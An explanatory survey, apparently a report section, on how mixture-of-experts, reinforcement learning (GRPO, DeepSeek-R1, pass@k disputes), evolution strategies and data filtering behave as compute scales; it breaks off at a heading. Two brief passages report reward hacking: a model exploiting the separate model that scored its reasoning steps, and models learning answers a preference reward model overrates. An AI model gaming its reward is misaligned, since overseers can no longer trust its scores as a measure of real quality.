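Google was the first large developer to invest heavily in expert models. Its GLaM model (2021) outperformed GPT-3 when given few or no examples, and used 49% fewer operations per token. The French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023. A month later DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, which had 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and performed about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek-V3, trained on restricted chips, followed in December 2024. Meta kept Llama 3 dense in 2024 to make training more stable, then switched to a mixture-of-experts design for Llama 4 in 2025. That July, Tian and colleagues called mixture-of-experts a dominant architecture for scaling language models efficiently.

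Developers usually switch to mixture-of-experts models because experts add parameters, and so room for knowledge, without a matching increase in compute. Designs have changed since 2022, when the best of these models used at most 64 large experts per layer. Ling-mini-beta has hundreds of small ones.

More compute can only partly explain the switch, because experts already saved compute in the small models of 2017. Developers also needed large datasets, fast connections between GPUs and reliable ways to balance work among the experts. But growing compute made some of the engineering easier. All of a model's experts have to fit in memory, even though only a few process any one token, and a large cluster has enough memory to hold them. It can also process larger batches, which give each expert more tokens to process at once.

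Engineering still limits how far developers can take the idea. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied expert models at Amazon with up to 79 billion parameters. When they counted only FLOP, loss kept falling as they made the models sparser, up to the limit of their data, where 98.5% of the parameters were inactive for any given token. But they calculated that the sparsest models would use GPUs so inefficiently that a cluster of four Nvidia B200 servers could not complete the planned training in the five days allowed. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than the sparsest design's. Training runs with up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that designs can rank differently by FLOP than by hardware time. The gains that Krajewski and Tian and their colleagues report count only FLOP, so a developer may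 save considerably less GPU time than those figures suggest.

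## Reinforcement learning on language models

For years, reinforcement learning gave language models only small gains. From 2024 it brought very large gains in mathematics and programming, although the basic algorithm had changed much less than the models it was applied to. This makes reinforcement learning the best candidate so far for a method that works well only above some threshold, but the threshold depends on more than model size.

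### How a model learns from its own answers

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text that already exists. In reinforcement learning it writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, samples k answers, y_1 to y_k, and moves the model's parameters in the direction

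(1/k) · Σ r(y_i) · ∇ log P(y_i),

where r(y_i) is an answer's score and ∇ log P(y_i) is the direction that raises its probability fastest. Researchers call such algorithms policy gradients, because "policy" is their word for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. (Evolution strategies, an alternative, try out random changes to the parameters instead.)

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a variant called GRPO that compares answers to the same question. The company sampled 16 answers per question and gave each one an advantage:

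A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of the 16 answers is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0, the right answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one about −0.26. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

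| Chance that a single answer is right | Chance of at least one right answer in 16 | Useful questions in a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

DeepSeek used batches of 32 questions. With a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of such batches would contain no useful question at all.

The signal fades gradually as the success rate falls. At a success rate of 0.1%, sampling about 1,700 answers instead of 16 would still give an 81% chance of at least one right answer. A threshold appears in practice because success rates can rise very fast as models improve. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right half the time solves the problem about 0.1% of the time. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it solves the problem about 11% of the time, and the chance of a useful group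 of 16 answers rises from 1.6% to 84%.

### Translation and web agents

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word sentences, so a model that starts by guessing at random will almost never produce a good translation. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, therefore started from a network that had already learned to predict words. They first applied REINFORCE to only the last few words of each sentence, then extended it in stages to the whole sentence (*Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, 2018). The method beat several strong baselines in translation, summarisation and image captioning. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, set a record for Chinese-to-English translation with reinforcement learning, but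 still described the training as unstable and hard to get right in large systems.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, asked where such gains came from. In simulations based on a real translation model, they gave one correct token the highest reward and tracked its probability. REINFORCE made that token the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it started as the second choice. If it started below fourth, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real model, when the right token was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

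Their full translation system improved only from 30.31 to 30.73 BLEU points, and some of that gain may not have come from the reward. When Choshen and colleagues gave every token the same reward, which carries no information, the model still tended to raise the probability of the tokens that were already most likely.

Choshen and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning was likely to help only where the pretrained model was already nearly right. This conclusion has aged well because it includes the condition it depends on. The fact that reinforcement learning had added 0.4 points to a translation score would, on its own, have been a much worse guide to 2025. By then the tasks had changed as well as the models. They had assumed a single correct token at each position, whereas training on mathematics problems can reward any line of reasoning that ends in the right number, so a model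 is more likely to succeed by chance.

Agents had a more severe form of the same problem. In OpenAI's early years, Karpathy worked on an agent for the Universe project that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that this was "way too early", because an agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward. The Universe agent lacked the representations that a network learns from pretraining on text. Developers now build computer-using agents on language models.

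That diagnosis is made in hindsight, but researchers could have made part of it at the time. Anyone running the agents could see how rarely they earned a reward, and Ranzato and colleagues had already shown the value of starting from a model trained on prediction. But no pretrained model then encoded enough information about web pages to serve as a starting point, and it was hard to foresee that predicting text would produce one.

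### From human preferences to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Reinforcement learning became a standard part of language model training through human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from it. InstructGPT used this method in 2022. The reward model can usually rank two bad answers, so the language model can improve before it produces a perfect one. But the language model may also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. DeepSeek ran into this problem and used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

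Mathematics and programming allow a stricter check, since a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code on tests. In 2022, a method called STaR had a model write step-by-step solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them. This is close to REINFORCE with scores of 0 and 1. Other researchers used process rewards, which score each step of a solution. These methods depended on models that could reason in writing, which larger models did better.

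In *Lecture 5* of a course on training language models after pretraining, Nathan Lambert points out that the key ideas were not new when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. He attributes their later success partly to more stable training and clean rewards. Several sources also suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became viable only with base models from about 2024.

In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method for training language models with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active) trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. It received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer as it learned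 to check its work and try other approaches.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this training at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. The reinforcement learning therefore took relatively little compute, but it needed a pretrained model that had taken much more.

DeepSeek also tried two more elaborate methods, but neither succeeded. The first was process rewards, which score each step of the model's reasoning. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and the model learned to exploit the separate model that scored them. The second was the tree search used in the Go program AlphaGo. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and the model meant to guide the search was hard to train.

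### DeepSeek's size threshold

DeepSeek's first experiments had used smaller models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion consistently failed to make meaningful gains on the AIME. Both models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on model capacity and advised researchers to use sufficiently large models.

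| Starting model | Parameters | Result on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Early dense model | 7 billion | no meaningful gain |
| Early mixture-of-experts model | 16 billion | no meaningful gain |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 7 billion | 22.3% after training |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 47.0% after training |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 671 billion | from 15.6% to 77.9% |

The third row, from the same paper, complicates this conclusion. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from another developer, is the same size as the dense model that failed. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for its developer's instruction-following version. DeepSeek chose a base model released before o1 so that its training data would not include o1-style reasoning. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much the base model gained, but it is good evidence that 7 billion parameters can be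 enough.

Small models can also learn the skill from examples. When DeepSeek trained models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, one with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% on the AIME and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. This suggests that the models that failed did so more because they lacked good attempts to learn from than because they were too small. The advice to use large models was sound for a team with ordinary base models in 2024, but it doesn't establish a minimum size for models trained on better data.

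### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this limit for a simplified language model. The model's internal features are fixed, only its last layer learns, and each question has exactly one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer a probability of α, a policy gradient can reduce the chance of error to ε after roughly

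(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

scored answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here γ measures how clearly the features separate right tokens from wrong ones. When α is 10%, the term 1/α is 10. When α is 0.1%, it is 1,000.

A model that guesses each of an answer's N tokens at random from k possibilities has α = k^−N. If k is 10 and N is 20, 1/α is 10^20. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that, in the worst case, an algorithm that learns only from final answers can need exponentially many of them to improve much on the base model, which they call the base model barrier. If a process reward checks every token, the number needed grows linearly with N and at most linearly with k, so the figure corresponding to 10^20 in this example is about 200.

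The theorem assumes a perfect check of each step, which DeepSeek found hard to build. Real models also learn new features and apply skills from one question to others, so practising easy problems can make hard ones reachable. The proof therefore explains why a weak start can require so much compute, but it doesn't identify which real models are too weak.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

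If training can only reinforce what a model already produces, it may not add any abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. The trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

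Suppose, for example, that a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average score from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it had answered correctly, so its successes were not just lucky guesses. They concluded that current reinforcement learning methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but often narrow the range of problems they can solve. Training on a stronger model's answers widened that range.

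These tests used mathematics, programming and visual problems, and pretraining data includes a lot of mathematics and programming. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) used artificial word problems so that they knew exactly what their models had seen. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then trained them with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. A solution counted only if every step was right.

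Training raised first-attempt accuracy on problems of the familiar length, but not pass@128. When Zhang and colleagues trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost always failed. They therefore attribute the conflicting results to problem difficulty, arguing that training adds abilities when the problems are just beyond what the model can reliably do.

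They also varied how much of the pretraining data was a particular type of story. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to that type when it made up 0 or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%. With model size held constant, that looks like a threshold in the data. The exact figure may not hold for real text, where skills overlap in uncontrolled ways.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in larger models. After training on 48,000 mathematics problems, the models usually did better on the first attempt but worse at pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, however, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% at pass@1024.

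They also compared the strategies in the model's answers before and after training. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. A larger sample from the base model might have contained those strategies, so this doesn't prove that they were new.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in two, users have gained something, even if the base model would have found the answer given enough attempts. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about when training will work. *Where RL Breaks* (Wang and Chen, 2026) notes that studies on both sides find that reinforcement learning builds only on skills the base model already has.

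### Pretraining data and denser rewards

Those skills depend on the model's pretraining data as well as its size. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra mathematics in its pretraining gained 29.7 points on a standard test before its training reward levelled off, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained 10.8. The Llama model reached a perfect training reward sooner, but often with reasoning that did not support its answers.

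The two families differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the data. Rahman and colleagues therefore continued the Llama model's pretraining on mathematics and then trained it on worked reasoning. After that, reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to new problems, even with very few examples or unreliable rewards. It had failed under those conditions before. This is stronger evidence because the model's size stayed the same.

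In their work, the signal was also missing for smaller models on a set of graph problems. These models got none of 16 sampled answers right, so the researchers used only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But not every gain in this field reflects the reward. The researchers cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as correct ones, a result similar to that of Choshen and colleagues' experiment with constant rewards.

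Wang and Chen added much less data. They retrieved 35 million tokens of pretraining text containing phrases that were common in failed attempts, such as "let's recheck". In 10 of 11 settings, continuing pretraining on this text before reinforcement learning worked better than using the same amount of text retrieved with neutral phrases. The gains were modest, at 2.0 points in one of the better cases, and repeated runs varied by about one point.

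A more informative reward can also help a small model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained the 0.8-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-0.8B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Earlier work had found reinforcement learning too unstable for models of this size unless they also learned from a larger model.

They compared three rewards in three runs each. Before training, the model's answers exactly matched the reference 9.2% of the time, averaged over seven tests.

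| Reward | Average score after up to 180 steps |
|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 0.271 |
| Partial credit for matching words | 0.305 |
| Partial credit, plus a minimum for well-formed answers | 0.307 |

The best single run, which was longer, reached 0.352. A full run cost only about $120 to $140 in rented compute.

Jayadas and colleagues suggest that exact matching did worst because in too many groups of answers, every answer scored zero. This is plausible, because they sampled five answers per question and fewer than 5% of answers matched exactly early in training, so at most about a fifth of the groups could have contained an exact match. But they did not record how often scores varied within a group, and they ranked the rewards using only three runs of each.

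This result shows that the threshold is not a fixed number of parameters, but it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's failures on the AIME. Looking up facts is a different task, and Qwen3.5-0.8B had already been trained further after pretraining, perhaps partly on a larger model's outputs. The experiment also didn't include a comparison with ordinary training on example answers, which might have produced similar gains. Still, a researcher who had ruled out all models below 32 billion parameters because of DeepSeek's report would have missed a cheap and useful experiment.

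A team can check for a training signal before it starts training by sampling several answers to each problem and counting the correct ones. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems with 1 to 15 correct answers out of 16, and Lambert reports that several developers keep those with pass rates of about 20 to 80%. The same test would have worked on older models and could have shown when they were ready to start learning, but it could not have predicted that R1-Zero would climb from 15.6% to 77.9%.

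### Returns to reinforcement learning compute

Once training works, developers need to know how much more of it to buy. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. They spent over 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a scaling law, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Pass rates can't exceed 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve:

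R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

A recipe can therefore learn quickly but have a low ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at a pass rate of 20% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from 20% to its ceiling in 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 61% and takes 5,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 GPU-hours, the first recipe leads, 35% to 32%. The curves cross at about 6,200 GPU-hours, and after 100,000 the second recipe leads, 59% to 49%. Khatri and colleagues found such reversals among real recipes and linked them to Sutton's bitter lesson.

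Some of the differences came from engineering details. The software that generated answers and the software that updated the model rounded numbers differently, so they computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A team that didn't know about this problem could easily have mistaken the lower ceiling for a limit of reinforcement learning itself.

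Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with their best recipe and closely predicted the next 50,000. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run to predict its results up to 45,000. These forecasts are useful, but they extend the data by a factor of only two or three, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws for pretraining covered many orders of magnitude. Cheng and colleagues later found that the accuracy of such forecasts varied with the training problems and the subject of the test.

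Each curve also describes a single model trained on a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fits because including them made the fits less stable. The curves can help a developer decide whether to continue a run that is already improving, but they can't predict how good a base model must be before it starts to learn.

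## Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies explore by sampling different models, whereas reinforcement learning samples different answers from one model. The algorithm adds small random numbers to all of a model's parameters, scores the changed copy, and repeats this with other random numbers. It then moves the original model towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly. Researchers revived the method for small networks in 2017 and for language models in 2025. Until then, they had mostly ignored it for language models because these have so many parameters.

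### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let θ be the model's list of parameters. Copy i has parameters θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the size of the change. If N copies get scores R_1 to R_N, then

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) · Σ R_i · ε_i

estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The algorithm takes a small step along ĝ and starts again. In practice, researchers usually standardise the scores first, much as GRPO does.

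Suppose a model has two parameters and a score of 5. The score rises by 3 for each unit added to the first parameter and by 1 for each unit added to the second, so the true gradient is (3, 1). Let σ be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let every random number be 1 or −1.

| ε | Score of the copy |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 4.6 |
| (1, −1) | 5.2 |
| (−1, 1) | 4.8 |

All four copies together give ĝ = (1.2, 0.4)/0.4 = (3, 1), which is exactly right. The first two alone give (0.8, 0.8)/0.2 = (4, 4), which still points uphill but has equal components because the two parameters always changed together.

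With billions of parameters and only a handful of copies, the method looks unworkable because almost all of each step goes in irrelevant directions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for every unit a step moves along the true gradient, it moves about √((d − 1)/N) units in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. For 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, that is about 15,000 units. Moving as far along the gradient as in irrelevant directions would take about 7 billion copies per step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient of a differentiable loss with roughly the work of three evaluations.

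### The first revival

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. Each processor knew the random seeds of all the others, so it could reconstruct their perturbations and had to send only its score. Distributed policy-gradient training, by contrast, had to exchange entire gradients.

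Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores across 80 machines. The first run used about 200 core-hours and the second 240, so the extra processors shortened training without reducing the total compute.

On Atari, evolution strategies trained for about an hour per game on 720 processors. They scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28 than A3C, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained for a day. They used about three times as many game frames as A3C but roughly the same compute, because they didn't need backpropagation or an estimate of future rewards. On six robot tasks, they needed 0.3 to 7.9 times as much simulated experience as TRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, to match its final performance.

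Salimans and colleagues knew the objection that, in theory, the number of steps needed for general problems grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They replied that the difficulty of the problem matters, not the number of parameters. For example, feeding a linear model every input twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder. They also got slightly better Atari results from the larger of two networks. The argument was good, but the evidence was thin because all their networks were small. The robot controllers they compared with TRPO had two layers of 64 units.

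*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that later work stayed at a few million parameters, and that researchers assumed much larger models were out of reach. A 2019 analysis had found that the amount of exploration needed grows with the square of the number of parameters. Teams that tried related methods on language models often changed only a small part of the model, in one case 325 parameters in the last layer. MeZO, a related method from 2023, tuned whole language models and saved a lot of memory, but Qiu and colleagues say it performed no better than existing methods.

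### Thirty copies for billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues tuned every parameter of seven language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies of each model per step. The task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The baselines were GRPO and an older reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, and all methods had the same number of training evaluations.

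| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Average of all seven | 7.7% | 25.6% | 29.1% | 44.1% |

The first row is relevant to the threshold for reinforcement learning. The smallest model solved about one problem in a thousand, so GRPO had almost no correct answers to reinforce. Evolution strategies still made progress, plausibly because changing the parameters can produce answers that the original model would hardly ever write.

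*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a replication that did not reproduce the lead. It used the same evolution code with a different implementation of GRPO. On two small models and with comparable compute, evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO but did not beat it. The paper gives implementations, hyperparameters and evaluation as possible reasons for the discrepancy. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO may have been weak, even though they searched a small grid of settings for each reinforcement learning run and used a single setting for their own method.

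The replication also found that the tuned models lost much more of their earlier abilities than models tuned with GRPO did. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises its explanation, which is that the updates were larger and changed more of the parameters. This is to be expected from a method that moves 15,000 units sideways for each unit forwards. Qiu and colleagues had seen the opposite when they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for short answers. Their model stayed closer to its original behaviour than the GRPO model did at a similar reward. The tasks and model sizes differ, so both results may be right.

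### EGGROLL

Thirty copies were also about as many as the hardware could conveniently handle. Each copy needs its own random number for every parameter, so a GPU spends its time fetching numbers instead of multiplying them. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a method called EGGROLL. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an ordinary perturbation needs 16.8 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead draw two lists of 4,096 random numbers and multiply each entry of one by each entry of the other. All copies then share the large multiplication by the original matrix, and each adds a small correction of its own.

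This made training about a hundred times as fast for billion-parameter models with large populations. The simpler perturbations make the estimate only slightly less accurate. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that they add only 0.098% to its variance at this matrix size when the score changes linearly with the parameters.

Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on the same hardware for the same amount of time. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO. They also used EGGROLL to tune a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours, and its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13% to 30%. GRPO would not fit in memory at that size, so this result has no reinforcement learning baseline.

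EGGROLL benefited from being tested on RWKV-7 models, which are recurrent and so save memory that could hold more copies. On Countdown, one GPU generated 1,024 answers at a time for EGGROLL and 64 for GRPO. When the same researchers tuned Qwen transformers, the two methods performed about equally. EGGROLL's lead is therefore at least as much evidence of how well evolution strategies suit recurrent models on current GPUs as of which method learns more from each answer.

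There is probably still room for improvements that take little compute. EGGROLL tries each random direction forwards and backwards. Kaya and Hashemi tried each one forwards only and compared each copy's score with the average of the others. In the same running time, this raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on GSM8K from 65.9% to 80.0%. With the same number of evaluations, there was no clear difference, so the gain came from fitting more updates into the time.

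### Few effective dimensions

The leading explanation for why 30 copies suffice is that useful changes to a pretrained model lie in few effective dimensions. Most of the billions of possible directions hardly affect the score, so random movement along them does little harm.

The formula of Dailey and colleagues makes this precise. The random part of a step has a squared length of about α²d/N, where α is the step size. What it costs depends on curvature, meaning how sharply the score bends downwards along a direction. If the curvatures of all d directions add up to T, the average is T/d, and the expected cost is

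½ · (α²d/N) · (T/d) = α²T/(2N).

The number of parameters cancels out, so if 1,000 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, T is 1,000 whether the model has a million parameters or ten billion. More copies reduce the penalty, but once it is small, adding more helps little. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

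In the same runs, all 30 copies often scored worse than the original, yet the step computed from them improved it. Random changes of that size nearly always lowered the score, but they lowered it less when they happened to point partly in a good direction. The method can therefore work without ever finding a better copy, as long as the differences between the copies' scores indicate which direction to move.

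Evidence for low dimensionality predates the second revival. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, cite studies from 2018 and 2021 in which training worked even when restricted to a small random subspace of the parameters. Larger language models needed smaller subspaces. In their own experiments, small populations found improvements in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When training continued with fixed settings, rewards rose and then fell. They attribute the quick gains to a few steep directions and the later decline to random drift that slowly adds up along many nearly flat ones. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the full set of curvatures, so the evidence for the central claim is still indirect.

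Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They added random changes to copies of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the share of copies that improved rose steadily with model size. They then made thousands of randomly changed copies of a model, kept the best 50, and chose each answer by a vote among them. This crude method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training FLOP.

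The comparison somewhat favors random guessing, which needs 50 models to answer each question, while PPO and GRPO answered once. Voting raised all three rival methods to about 79% on Countdown. Much of the gain was also superficial. When a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from correcting wrong answers.

Random guessing did not improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, helped a little at 0.5 billion, and helped much more at around 1.5 billion. Without pretraining, results stayed near zero at every size.

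The number 30 is not special. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces some failures of very small populations to standardising the scores. With two copies, the standardised scores are always 1 and −1, so a difference of one lucky answer counts as much as a difference of a hundred answers. Without this step, training with two copies worked on models of up to 7 billion parameters, though the paper does not claim that two are always enough.

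### More compute or a different problem

Pretraining changed the problem that evolution strategies had to solve. Between the two revivals, the number of parameters increased more than a thousandfold, while the population, meaning the number of copies of the model, fell to 30. If compute alone had revived the method, the population should have grown along with the models. (Later papers disagree about the 2017 population: Qiu and colleagues put it at 10,000, and Sarkar and colleagues at no more than 1,440.) Compute still mattered a great deal, but developers had used it for pretraining with backpropagation.

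Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model from scratch, with populations of 2 to 1,048,576. The smallest population did badly. The largest reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained with backpropagation, but took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer also used plain gradient descent, not the adaptive optimisers that developers normally prefer. More compute did make evolution strategies work here, but few developers would use so much more than backpropagation needs. Small populations can also work without pretraining. Dailey and colleagues trained a network with 60,000 parameters on MNIST digits from a random start with only 16 copies, presumably because the task is so easy.

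Researchers could have foreseen part of this. By 2021 they had the 2017 argument about effective dimension and measurements showing that it was low in pretrained language models. An experiment with thirty copies per step would have taken little compute. But if evolution strategies need as strong a starting point as random guessing does, someone who ran the experiment on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 might well have seen no improvement, and would have thought this confirmed that the method could not handle so many parameters.

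## Data filters and optimisers whose advantage shrinks with scale

Researchers gave up on evolution strategies too early. They can also make the opposite mistake and keep a method because it did well in a small test, even though its advantage disappears in larger runs. Possible examples are filters that remove poor text before pretraining and newer optimisers, algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Filters can become harmful at high compute, at least when text is scarce. The evidence on optimisers is less clear, because many of the early gains came from badly tuned comparisons.

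### Better text or more text

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of its pages look worthless, so developers filter it. Some filters apply simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeat the same lines. Others use a small classifier to score each page for quality.

Strict filters discard most of the data. One widely used dataset, DCLM-Baseline, keeps 3.8 trillion of about 240 trillion tokens. A developer who needs fewer tokens than that can train on only the good pages, without repeating any, and loses nothing by discarding the rest. But at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, so its developer has to train on the good pages more than five times or add worse ones.

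Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether it is better to filter training data when compute keeps growing but the supply of text does not. Forethought's example of a gain that shrinks with compute comes from this study. They did not have enough compute to train on the whole archive, so they drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from it and applied five filters. The table also shows how many times a training run of 10 billion tokens passes through each dataset.

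| Filter | Share kept | Distinct tokens | Passes in 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 15 |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 30 |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% | 304 million | 33 |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb (these rules and similar ones) | 13% | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, minus duplicates and low-scoring pages) | 2.1% | 14 million | 710 |

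Mohri and colleagues trained models with between 15 million and 7 billion parameters for many different lengths. They measured the models' loss on three collections of fairly clean text, which if anything favoured the filters.

With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered pool was still behind those trained with the four looser filters after 100 billion tokens, and seemed unlikely to catch up. With 330 million or more, the unfiltered pool overtook all five filters, and did so earlier as models grew. When Mohri and colleagues compared the best result at each compute budget, the unfiltered pool went from worst to best as the budget increased. They also enlarged the DCLM-Baseline set from 14 million to 100 million tokens, in case its small size had made the comparison unfair, but it still did worse than the unfiltered pool once models were large enough and trained for long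 enough.

### Why large models tolerate junk

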